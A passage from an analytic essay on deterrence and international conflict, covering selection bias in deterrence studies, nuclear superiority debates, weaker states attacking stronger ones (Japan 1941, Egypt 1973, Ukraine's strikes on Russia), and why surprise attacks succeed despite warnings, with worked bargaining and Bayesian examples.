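In this invented example, looking strong prevents 12 attacks. However, a researcher who studied only the crises would find that deterrence worked in 80 per cent of the weak country's crises and 20 per cent of the strong country's. They might conclude that strength makes deterrence less effective.

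Fearon argues that something similar happened when Lebow and Stein removed cases with unconvincing threats. Leaders often suffer politically if they make a threat and then back down. An opportunist will therefore avoid threatening a defender it expects to fight, but a state that is willing to go to war may threaten it anyway. As a result, a defender's threats can be most believable in the crises where they are least likely to work.

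Germany's decisions in July 1914 illustrate the argument. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg seems to have thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia's mobilisation convinced German leaders that Russia would fight, but they went ahead because they had already accepted that risk. They had thought British intervention was less likely. When Britain issued a clearer warning on 29 July, Bethmann twice urged restraint on Austria, although the Germans still weren't sure that Britain would fight. By then Austria was too committed for his brief effort to succeed.

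Fearon contrasts this with a dispute in 1903, when Germany used gunships to pressure Venezuela to pay its debts. German diplomats had not expected the United States to resist. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a powerful fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany accepted arbitration. Roosevelt may not have been willing to go to war, but Germany was looking for an easy gain, so he didn't need to convince it that he was certain to fight.

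These cases fit Fearon's theory, but they do not rule out Lebow and Stein's psychological explanation. Lebow and Stein think leaders who feel a strong need to act ignore warnings or react to them with anger. Either theory could explain a low rate of successful deterrence in a sample of mostly highly motivated attackers.

Selection should also make Huth and Russett's finding about local forces surprising. If an attacker knew that the local balance favoured the defender and threatened anyway, those forces should not have made it back down. One possible explanation is that defenders can send troops after a crisis begins, and the attacker could not have fully accounted for these reinforcements when it issued its threat.

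Studying every pair of states, as Bremer did, avoids this problem because it includes rivals that never had a crisis. But it also includes many countries that nobody needed to deter.

### Do more warheads win crises?

Selection also affects the debate about whether a larger nuclear arsenal gives a state an advantage. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* discusses research finding that governments have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages. They have done so even though extra warheads might seem pointless when two states can each destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually could. This ability to retaliate is called a second-strike capability.

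Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that superiority still matters because the state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. It can therefore accept a higher risk of war during a crisis, which makes its rival more likely to give way. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, are more sceptical about compellence, the use of threats to make a rival change what it is doing or give something up. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for this because using them could ruin the territory a state wants and provoke an international backlash.

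The two studies count different things:

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1950–2001 | More than 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 |
| Advantage | More warheads than the rival | Having nuclear weapons |
| Success | Winning the crisis, including by preserving the status quo | Making the rival change the status quo |
| Main result | The side with more warheads is more likely to win | Nuclear states succeed 20% of the time, others over 30% |

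Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, puts the advantage at more than tenfold. But Sechser and Fuhrmann describe his results as little better than a coin flip, because the superior side won only ten of the 20 crises. Both descriptions could mislead. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's table, the inferior side won only two crises and eight had no winner, so the superior side won ten of the 12 they classify as clear victories. Those ten include the Suez crisis, even though the table lists both superpowers as winners.

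Even this record is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States accounts for seven of the ten victories, and its success might reflect its wealth, allies or conventional forces. Kroenig's analysis controls for conventional strength, but 20 crises are too few to separate all these influences reliably.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in which crises are counted. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, argue that the 1964 Congo crisis should not count because the United States was helping a Belgian rescue mission and had no direct confrontation with Soviet forces. They also think estimates of Indian and Pakistani arsenals are too uncertain to say who was ahead in 1999 and 2001. Removing these three crises, all counted as wins for the superior side, leaves it with seven wins out of nine. If each crisis were a fair coin toss, the superior side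 would win at least seven of nine about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for at least ten of 12.

Higgins and colleagues found a more technical problem in Kroenig's main analysis. He counted each of his 26 pairs of opponents twice, once from each side. The two entries are closely related, because one side's victory is the other's defeat, but a coding error kept his calculations from accounting for this correctly. After Higgins and colleagues fixed the error and adjusted for the small sample, the p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.072, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. They found a more consistent association between winning and having a second-strike capability, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

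Kroenig notes that Sechser and Fuhrmann's published results show no significant relationship between conventional military strength and successful threats, and that some of their additional tests even suggest weaker states do better. He takes this as a sign that something is wrong with their data. Another possible explanation is that strong states demand more. If a strong state demanded a province, a weak one demanded a village, and each succeeded half the time, their success rates would be equal, but the strong state would still have gained much more from its power.

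Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that most of the crises and threats in both datasets involved no nuclear threat. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened nuclear use. Three plausibly succeeded: the United States against Japan in 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

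The size of a state's nuclear arsenal may not predict whether it wins a nuclear crisis, because a state that knows about its rival's weapons can avoid a crisis it doesn't want to risk. States that enter one anyway are likely to be strongly committed, so the result depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. Japan in 1945 was different because it had not known about the atomic bomb when it went to war. Downes and Glaser expect the nuclear balance to matter more after this kind of surprise, but one case from the end of a long war is weak evidence.

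Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that nuclear crises work in different ways, which makes the statistical results sensitive to which cases researchers choose and how they classify them. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding is less discouraging for a leader trying to avoid attack than it first appears, because they accept that nuclear weapons can deter. Kroenig counts the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object that preventing a Chinese attack would be deterrence, not compellence. That distinction matters for their theory, but a defender wants to prevent an attack whichever term applies. They also doubt that American nuclear superiority was the reason China held back.

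### When states without nuclear weapons attack states that have them

Countries without nuclear weapons sometimes attack countries that have them. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 although Egyptian leaders suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) examines why non-nuclear states take this risk, using Iraq's confrontations with the United States, Egypt's with Israel, China's with the United States in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union's with the United States early in the Cold War.

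Using a nuclear weapon would do a state serious political and military harm, so a state will usually use one only if the stakes are very high. A weaker rival can exploit this by keeping its attack limited. According to Lanoszka's (2020) book review, *Lessons from Conflicts Between Nuclear and Non-Nuclear States* (summary reproduced in Cameron, *Non-Nuclear vs Nuclear Adversaries*), a nuclear state that can protect its vital interests with conventional forces has no need to use nuclear weapons. A large conventional lead can therefore make the threat of nuclear retaliation less believable.

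China had no nuclear weapons in 1950 when it sent hundreds of thousands of troops to fight American forces in Korea. The intervention badly set back the American advance but did not threaten the survival of the United States. Before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, its army might have overrun much of western Europe, which could have given the United States a reason to use atomic bombs. By Avey's reasoning, the Soviet Union therefore had more cause to be careful than China, even though it was stronger. Its disputes with the United States in that period did not become a war.

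Deterrence may still have limited what the attackers did. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired conventional missiles at Israel but did not use its chemical weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation is one possible reason, though historians disagree about how important it was. Avey's cases are useful for studying how leaders weigh the danger, but they can't show how often nuclear weapons prevent attacks, because most are confrontations that did occur.

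The war in Ukraine provides two recent tests. On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and seized more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to Ukraine. It was the largest foreign ground incursion into Russia since the Second World War. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had enough conventional forces to recover the territory, and by the following spring had retaken nearly all of it with help from North Korean troops.

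On 1 June 2025, Ukraine went further and attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces. Its agents had smuggled drones into Russia in trucks, and the drones struck long-range bombers at several air bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten. Russia had warned in its published nuclear doctrine that it might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked military sites essential to its nuclear response. But it still had its land-based missiles and submarines, so it could retaliate against a nuclear attack even after losing some bombers. It continued to bombard Ukraine with conventional missiles and drones.

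Both operations fit Avey's argument, because Ukraine inflicted serious losses without making nuclear use clearly worthwhile for Russia. But they are weak evidence of whether Ukraine would have attacked a stronger neighbour in peacetime. Russia had launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so Ukraine was already suffering much of the harm that normally deters a weaker state from starting a war. This made the value of not attacking very low in the earlier inequality for a rival's decision to attack.

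Russia's nuclear arsenal probably restrained Ukraine's supporters more than it restrained Ukraine. The United States and its allies did not send troops to fight Russia, and for long periods they restricted Ukraine's use of their missiles against targets inside Russia. Western leaders said openly that they wanted to avoid a direct war between nuclear powers. They also had other reasons to stay out, such as cost and likely opposition from voters, so their restraint can't be attributed to nuclear weapons alone. A study that counted only attacks on Russian territory would record Ukraine's operations but miss any Western intervention that Russia's weapons prevented.

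## Why do weaker states attack stronger ones?

Ukraine struck targets in Russia after Russia invaded it, but weaker states have also started wars. In *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), the political scientist T. V. Paul challenges the assumption that superiority deters attack. He examines six such attacks: Japan's on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Pakistan's attack on India in 1965, Egypt's on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982.

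Leaders of weaker states tend to attack for some mix of four reasons: they think their chances will soon get worse, they want something they can take without fully defeating the enemy, they expect the stronger side to care less about the outcome, and they find the status quo intolerable. A larger capability lead does not counter all four reasons equally well.

Whether a state counts as weaker also depends on the measure. Arreguin-Toft (2001) calls a state strong if it has at least ten times its opponent's material power, which he calculates from population and armed forces. Neither Japan in 1941 nor Egypt in 1973 was weak in that sense. Japan had about half as many people as the United States and a large army already in the field, and Egypt had roughly ten times as many people as Israel. But Japan was far behind in industry, and Egypt in air power and armoured warfare.

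### A closing window

War is destructive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, dividing the stake about 80 to 20 gives each side roughly what it could expect from a war, without the destruction. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses this example to explain Fearon's work. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why such deals fail. States hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and they cannot always commit to keeping a deal in the future. Fearon attributes preventive war to this commitment problem, and argues that a shift in power would not cause a war by itself.

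Suppose two states dispute an oilfield that yields 1 a year for ten years. A war would settle who gets all of the remaining income. This year the weaker state would win with probability 0.4, at a cost of 1, so attacking is worth

$$0.4 \times 10 - 1 = 3.$$

From next year, its chance of winning drops to 0.1. With nine years of income left, attacking would then be worth

$$0.1 \times 9 - 1 = -0.1.$$

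The weaker state would no longer have a credible threat, so the leader would have no reason to give it anything. The most the leader can offer now is this year's income, worth 1. Attacking is worth 3, so the weaker state attacks.

Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal that lasted would. If the war also costs the leader 1, the leader can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from fighting. If it instead paid the weaker state 0.4 a year for ten years, the weaker state would receive 4 and the leader would keep 6. But once the weaker state's chance of winning has fallen, the leader has a strong incentive to stop paying. To prevent the war, the leader must either bind itself in advance, for example by accepting limits on its forces or a guarantee from a third country, or find a way to pay at least 3 immediately.

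The same arithmetic shows when a larger lead helps. In the table, the most the leader can credibly offer is this year's income plus what the weaker state could still win by going to war next year.

| Chance of winning now | Chance from next year | Value of attacking now | Leader's best credible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.00 | Attack |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 3.15 | Peace |
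| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.00 | Attack |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Peace |

An existing lead can deter an attack. If the weaker state's present chance of winning is 0.2 or less, this year's income is enough to buy it off. A lead that the stronger state is about to gain has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting worse for the weaker state without making an attack today any harder. If the decline is slow, however, the weaker state will have enough bargaining power next year to make waiting worthwhile. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks, in which a state strikes first because it fears that its rival is about to.

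A weaker state may attack a stronger one because it expects its chances to get worse. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) describes how Japan's leaders in 1904 compared their seven modern battleships with the 12 or more that Russia would have in the Pacific by 1905. In 1965 Pakistan had new American tanks and fighters, and India was halfway through a five-year programme to modernise its forces. Pakistan's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said India would be too strong to beat once its new arms factories reached full production.

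Paul also describes earlier occasions when some of the same governments held back. Many Japanese leaders wanted to attack Russia in 1895, but they thought their forces were too weak, and they had no great-power ally. Egypt planned a war for 1971 but called it off, largely because Soviet weapons had not arrived. These cases suggest that a lead can deter even a government that wants to fight.

The list of wars makes the evidence for closing windows look stronger than it is. Paul chose his cases to illustrate the argument, and historians can find a general who warned that waiting would be too late in almost any war. Windows also close without a war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, or China before its first in 1964, although some American officials proposed it. In both cases, the stronger state was about to lose its advantage. Burdette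 and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

### Small aims and unequal stakes

A weaker state can improve its odds by pursuing a smaller goal. John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) distinguishes three strategies for an attacker. In an attrition strategy, it wears the enemy down in a series of large battles. In a blitzkrieg, it breaks through the front with tanks and aircraft and cuts the defenders off from behind. In a limited aims strategy, it quickly seizes a piece of territory, usually by surprise, and then defends it. The stronger state must then either attack prepared positions or accept the loss.

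Suppose a weaker state values conquering its stronger neighbour at 100 but has a 5 per cent chance of success, while it values seizing a border province at 20 and has a 60 per cent chance. Before the costs of war, the expected value of attempting the conquest is 5, and that of attempting to seize the province is 12. If the stronger state doubled its total forces but kept the new troops far from the border, the expected value of attacking the province would not change much.

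A weaker state that attacks with limited aims runs a risk, because it cannot decide when the war ends. According to Paul, the plan works only if the defender does not widen the war. Paul adds that an attacker often expects outside powers to stop the fighting while it still holds what it took.

Weaker states may also expect the stronger state to decide that the territory isn't worth a war. In 1982, Argentina's military government expected Britain to respond to an invasion of the Falklands with protests and then negotiations. Britain was a nuclear power with a better navy, but the islands were about 13,000 kilometres away and had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, and Britain was planning to withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the area. Britain instead sent a fleet and recaptured the islands in ten weeks. Argentina may have been right that British politicians cared little about the islands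 before the invasion, but the invasion made them care. An attacker that relies on indifference has to predict how much the stronger state will care about the territory after the humiliation of losing it.

As the earlier inequality showed, a state that finds the status quo intolerable can attack without much confidence in any of this. Domestic politics may be what makes the status quo intolerable. Paul notes that Argentina's rulers feared that inaction over the Falklands would bring down their government. More British weapons would not have removed that fear.

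### Japan in 1941

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years. It imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and at least three-quarters of that came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). In July, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets. He meant to keep some oil flowing, but his officials refused every Japanese application, and Britain and the Netherlands imposed similar measures. Japan's oil imports from all three stopped.

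Japanese officials gave different estimates of how long their oil would last, but on any of them, waiting would make Japan weaker. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. In September Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's planning board, said that stocks would run out by the following June or July even with strict limits on civilian use. Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, warned in November that the armed forces would have no oil in two years.

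The naval balance was also about to change. In 1940 Congress had authorised a 70 per cent increase in the size of the American navy. Japanese planners projected their own fleet's tonnage as a share of the American total:

| Year | Japanese tonnage as a share of American |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

In *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, Morton reports that Japan's army and navy thought their plan would be extremely risky, and perhaps impossible, by March 1942. By then American naval strength would have grown, and reinforcements would have reached the Philippines.

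Japan planned to seize Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies and defend them behind a ring of fortified islands, not to conquer the United States. The raid on Pearl Harbor, which caught the base unprepared despite general warnings of war, was meant to keep the American fleet away meanwhile. Planners estimated that the United States would need 18 months to two years before it could go on the offensive. They expected Japan to have its own oil by then, and hoped that Americans would prefer a settlement to a long and bloody war. A paper for a conference with the emperor on 6 September conceded that an American surrender was almost out of the question, but expressed hope that Japanese victories or the defeat of Britain would change American public opinion.

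The same paper describes a version of the commitment problem. It predicted that if Japan made concessions for a temporary peace, the United States would grow stronger and demand more. This prediction had some basis. In November the head of the American navy and the army's chief war planner, General Leonard Gerow, both supported a temporary agreement. Gerow argued that even a short peace would allow the United States to complete its defences in the Philippines. A truce would have left Japan dependent on oil that Washington could cut off again, while the military balance moved against Japan.

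A larger American lead might have deterred Japan if it had already existed. If Japan's navy had been at 30 per cent of American strength in 1941, its commanders would have found it much harder to support the plan. Record reports that the army saw no reason to examine the chances of winning a war with America as long as the navy did not call it unwinnable. But the United States had announced its naval expansion years before most of the ships would be ready, which gave Japan a reason to attack and time to do it. American attempts to show strength in the Pacific also gave Japan both a reason and an opportunity to attack. The government kept its fleet in Hawaii and sent a few dozen long-range bombers to the Philippines, too few to stop a Japanese advance. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, remarked that bringing the fleet within striking distance of Japan had also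 put it within Japan's reach.

Even an overwhelming American fleet might not have deterred Japan while the embargo continued. Washington wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina before it would restore trade, and Nagano told the September conference that Japan should go down fighting rather than submit. It is hard to know how literally he meant this. On 2 December, with the attack force already at sea, he ordered the fleet to turn back if the two governments reached a settlement. Japan's leaders still preferred a deal on their own terms to war, and the terms Washington offered may have mattered more than the number of American ships.

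Some historians attribute the attack on Pearl Harbor to miscalculation. Samuel Eliot Morison called it "a strategic imbecility", and there is plenty of evidence that Japan's leaders made serious mistakes. Many Japanese officers thought Americans were too comfortable and divided to endure a long war. The leadership also assumed that attacking only British and Dutch colonies would bring the United States into the war. Roosevelt would have struggled to persuade Congress to fight for those colonies, but the attack on Hawaii removed that obstacle. Yamamoto himself had warned that capturing Hawaii, or even San Francisco, would not be enough to win.

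Scott Sagan, whom Record cites, considers Japan's decision to go to war rational because its leaders spent months debating two options they hated. Morton thinks they would probably have chosen war even if they had fully understood the risks, but this is hard to test. Part of his evidence is a Japanese prince's statement that the country was doomed to collapse even without a war, but the prince said this in 1949, when he had reason to present the war as unavoidable.

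Both explanations can be partly right. In the worked example, the weaker state attacks only if it thinks its present chance of winning is above 0.2. A state that believes its chance is 0.4 when it is really 0.1 has made a serious mistake, but it would have less reason to hurry if it expected the same odds next year. The closing window explains why Japan attacked in 1941, and its leaders' misjudgement of how Americans would respond helps to explain why they thought they had a chance. The United States would have found it hard to correct that misjudgement in advance, because no American statement could have proved that the public would support years of war.

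### Egypt in 1973

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. The war destroyed 85 per cent of Egypt's air force and 80 per cent of its ground equipment, according to Valens Global's *Sadat's War Strategy*. Israeli troops then held the east bank of the Suez Canal, which stayed closed and earned Egypt nothing. In February 1971 President Anwar Sadat offered to reopen the canal if Israel partially withdrew, but the two sides could not agree. When he proposed war in 1972, many of his senior commanders objected that the army wasn't ready.

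Sadat (1973) gave his reasons for attacking in *Directive from President Sadat to the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces*, dated 1 October. He wrote that Israel had occupied Arab land for more than six years and was relying on American help to impose its will. In his *Strategic Directive* of 5 October, he ordered the army to break the ceasefire to end the military deadlock, inflict the greatest possible losses, and liberate occupied land in stages. The army could make progress on all three tasks without defeating Israel.

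The attack began the next day, together with a Syrian attack in the north. Israel was counting on its aircraft and tanks to stop any crossing, so Egypt prepared for both. Anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side of the canal protected a strip of land 10 to 15 kilometres wide on the other bank. Soldiers crossed in boats with portable anti-tank missiles, and engineers used high-pressure water pumps to cut through the Israeli sand ramparts so that tanks could follow over bridges. The army then dug in under its missile cover and waited for the Israelis to counterattack. They did so on 8 October and lost heavily.

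On 14 October Sadat ordered his tanks to advance further into Sinai to relieve the pressure on Syria. They left the protection of the missiles, and Egypt lost about 250 of them in a day. Israeli forces then crossed the canal westward. The Egyptian army had the same soldiers and weapons as the week before, so the contrast suggests that much of its early success came from the limited plan.

Egypt wanted the ground mainly to restart diplomacy. Sadat hoped that heavy casualties would convince Israelis that holding Sinai was dangerous, and that a crisis would force the superpowers to pay attention. He also thought he was running out of time. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving, and he feared that they would settle the Middle East between them or leave it as it was. Paul recounts that Sadat told his adviser Mohammed Heikal in September that Egypt would receive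 no more arms and was at the peak of its military capacity.

Egypt's restraint in 1971 suggests that a larger Israeli lead could have deterred the 1973 attack, but only if the lead was in the right capabilities. Israel already had the better air force, and more aircraft would have made little difference unless they could destroy Egypt's missile batteries. A stronger force on the canal, however, might have made the crossing look hopeless. Israel's suspected nuclear weapons were little help against an army that stopped a few kilometres into Sinai.

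A larger lead could also have made Egypt more determined. The safer Israel felt in Sinai, the less reason it had to offer to return any of it, and Sadat's main grievance was that nothing was changing. A visible Israeli programme to defeat the new missiles might have persuaded him to attack sooner, since Egypt's leaders believed their advantage would last only until Israel could do so. An Israeli offer on Sinai might therefore have done more to prevent the war than additional weapons, but nobody can be sure that Sadat would have accepted terms acceptable to Israel.

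The case that Sadat miscalculated is stronger than his reputation suggests. When the fighting stopped, Israeli troops were about 100 kilometres from Cairo and had surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Israel's failure to act on warnings had helped Egypt cross the Suez Canal, and American pressure saved the Third Army from destruction. The Strategy Bridge's *1973 Arab–Israeli War* notes that one could attribute Sadat's political gains to luck and his opponent's mistakes. There is also some doubt about how limited his plan was. Egypt had told Syria that its army would advance to the mountain passes deep in Sinai, although its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, later wrote that this was meant only to satisfy the Syrians. *October 1st, 1973 The Yom Kippur War*, a web page that reproduces Sadat's two orders, acknowledges that they come from his autobiography. He had reason to publish documents that made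 the outcome look intended.

But Sadat was right that a limited attack could lead to a settlement, and this mattered most. He needed outside help to survive the war he had started, and the superpowers intervened. The United States then began to broker agreements, and under a peace treaty Israel had returned all of Sinai except a small disputed area by 1982. Egypt had attacked soldiers on land that most governments considered Egyptian, and Israel could eventually accept Sadat's goal because it could return that land without endangering its existence. Japan, by contrast, had attacked the United States' own territory, after which American leaders wanted Japan's unconditional surrender.

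## Why do attacks come as a surprise despite warnings?

Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973 surprised countries that had evidence of a coming war, so a leader can't assume that it will notice an attack in advance. The Forge, an Australian military website, divides researchers who study surprise attacks into two schools. Orthodox researchers think that international politics will always produce surprises, and most of them believe that victims usually had warning but failed to use it. Revisionists reply that the warning was often too vague to use, and that governments can stop attacks when they have better warning.

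### The warnings before Pearl Harbor

The orthodox view comes mainly from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which argued that American officials had true signals of the attack but that noise, meaning irrelevant or misleading evidence, hid them. Some of the noise pointed to a Japanese advance into South-East Asia or Siberia. The evidence was split among different agencies, and secrecy kept some of it from people who needed it. After the attack, it was easy to see which signals had mattered.

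American codebreakers could read the main cipher of Japan's diplomats, and they called the resulting intelligence Magic. According to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history of the navy's codebreaking, couriers took translations each day to a small group in Washington, which included the secretaries of war, the navy and state, the heads of the army and navy, and the president's naval aide. Commanders elsewhere did not normally receive them, because Washington wanted to protect the source and evaluate the intelligence itself. After July 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, received nothing directly from Magic.

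The diplomatic messages showed that talks were failing and that Japan was becoming more hostile, but they contained no military plans. In the most suggestive one, dated 24 September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. The Americans translated the message on 9 October but did not send it to Kimmel. It now looks like preparation for an air raid, but at the time Japanese diplomats were also collecting information about ships and aircraft in Panama, Manila and ports on the American west coast.

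Washington sent Hawaii warnings. On 24 November Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, told his commanders that Japan might make a surprise move in any direction. Three days later he sent them a war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. Japan attacked the first three on the first day of the war and Borneo about a week later, so the forecast was good but left out Hawaii. Small Wars Journal calls Pearl Harbor a tactical surprise rather than a strategic one because the United States had planned for a war with Japan for decades.

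General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, replied to a similar warning that he had taken precautions against sabotage. Nobody in Washington told him that this was not enough. His men parked their aircraft close together to guard them more easily, which also made them easier to bomb.

On the morning of 7 December, an American destroyer sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance more than an hour before the raid. Soon after 7 a.m., a radar crew reported a large group of approaching aircraft, but the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California. Washington sent another warning that morning, but it arrived after the attack, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*.

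If Wohlstetter is right, collecting more information may not prevent surprise, because it adds noise as well as signals. We would also expect investigators to find overlooked clues after an attack. They did after Pearl Harbor, but this is weak support for her theory, since a large enough archive will contain something that seems to foretell almost any event.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good intelligence service will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an attack begins in one week out of 500. The service raises an alarm before 90 per cent of attacks, but also in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is true:

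$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9\times0.002}{0.9\times0.002+0.05\times0.998}\approx0.035.$$

Over 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, the service would raise about 25 false alarms and at most one true alarm. It can make its alarms more believable by waiting for other sources to agree, or by finding a source that rarely gives false alarms.

| Condition for an alarm | Share of attacks detected | Quiet weeks with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is true |
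|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary source | 90% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Two independent sources agree | 81% | 0.25% | 39% |
| Three independent sources agree | 73% | 0.0125% | 92% |
| One very precise source | 90% | 0.1% | 64% |

Waiting for three sources makes an alarm convincing, but the service then misses more than a quarter of attacks. In practice, the sources may not be independent, because two embassies can report the same rumour without realising it.

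A government can have good reason to act on an alarm that is probably false. If the chance of an attack is 3.5 per cent, going on alert is worthwhile when it would prevent damage at least 29 times as great as its cost. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor. In its model, an analyst updates the probabilities of several scenarios as signals arrive and decides whether to warn now or wait to learn more. Waiting may improve the warning, but it leaves less time to respond.

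Because wars are rare, someone who never predicts one can have an excellent record. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year he told worried colleagues that their predictions of war were wrong, and he boasted that he had made only two mistakes.

### Can better organisation prevent surprise?

Betts argues that no reform can eliminate intelligence failure, because evidence about another government's intentions is ambiguous, leaders are reluctant to accept bad news, and the reforms that follow one disaster weaken before the next. He blames major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who miss relevant facts.

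Every remedy also has drawbacks. If analysts always assume the worst, the government will spend heavily on alerts, may frighten its rival, and will eventually stop listening to them. Israel's chief of staff, for example, lost credibility by overestimating the danger of war in May 1973, and his colleagues discounted his views that October. A government can appoint a devil's advocate to challenge the prevailing view, but colleagues may learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree. It can let several agencies argue their cases to the leader, but then a busy non-expert has to choose between experts.

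Fixing one failure can cause the opposite one. Betts notes that American leaders misjudged the 1974 Cyprus crisis partly because they relied on the latest raw reports instead of considered analysis. In 1973, American officials had disregarded signs of war because analysts had concluded in their finished assessments that war was unlikely. A rule telling leaders to trust the analysts would have helped in 1974 but not in 1973.

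A successful warning may also look like a false alarm. If the intended victim mobilises and the attacker cancels its plans, the predicted attack never happens, and the analysts whose warning prevented it may lose credibility.

Betts's theory predicts that surprises will continue whatever governments do, and they have, but reform may still make them rarer. A country that fails to foresee one attack in ten is much safer than one that fails to foresee nine in ten, even though neither can avoid every failure. The theory also gives governments a reason to prepare for failure as well as try to prevent it. *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (Bar, 2025) therefore recommends that agencies develop ways to help a country recover after a surprise.

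### How expectations shape the evidence

Robert Jervis and Ephraim Kam, who both studied how officials form judgements, attribute surprise mainly to people's tendency to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. This tendency is usually sensible, because most reports that contradict a well-founded belief are wrong. But it can lead an analyst to dismiss, one by one, pieces of evidence that would be convincing together.

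For example, an analyst might put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent and then receive three independent reports, each five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if none is. The first report alone raises the chance to about 9 per cent, and all three raise it to about 72 per cent. If the analyst dismisses each report as a training exercise and forgets it before the next arrives, the estimate never rises above 9 per cent.

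The Cuban missile crisis shows how an expectation can mislead analysts. In September 1962 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba because it was too risky. *Adventures in Intelligence*, the opening chapter of Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails*, quotes Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, as later explaining that his analysts could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. Photographs taken in October persuaded the Americans almost immediately that the missiles were there, because nobody could explain the sites as anything else.

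Expectations, unlike noise, also explain why officers at Pearl Harbor dismissed an air attack they had thought about for years. It had been a standard scenario in fleet exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and E-International Relations cites a January 1941 letter in which the navy secretary warned Hawaii that a war might begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or its base. Yet Kimmel, Short and their senior staff thought there was practically no chance of an air raid while the fleet was there, according to Time's account of the first official inquiry. *Critical Period*, a chapter of a later army board report, contrasts Kimmel's testimony that he had no reason to expect an air attack with his own earlier plans, which treated one as the main danger.

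A planner can list a danger without expecting it. The officer who took the radar report before the attack on Pearl Harbor knew that American bombers were due from roughly that direction, which made it easy to assume the radar had detected them. If expectations are the main problem, people who see the same evidence but hold different beliefs should disagree about whether an attack is coming. More evidence should help only when it is hard to reconcile with what they already believe.

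### Deception and risk in June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million soldiers. Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo had reported the preparations, German reconnaissance aircraft had repeatedly crossed the border, and Winston Churchill had sent Stalin a warning in April. Soviet forces were still so unprepared that they lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground.

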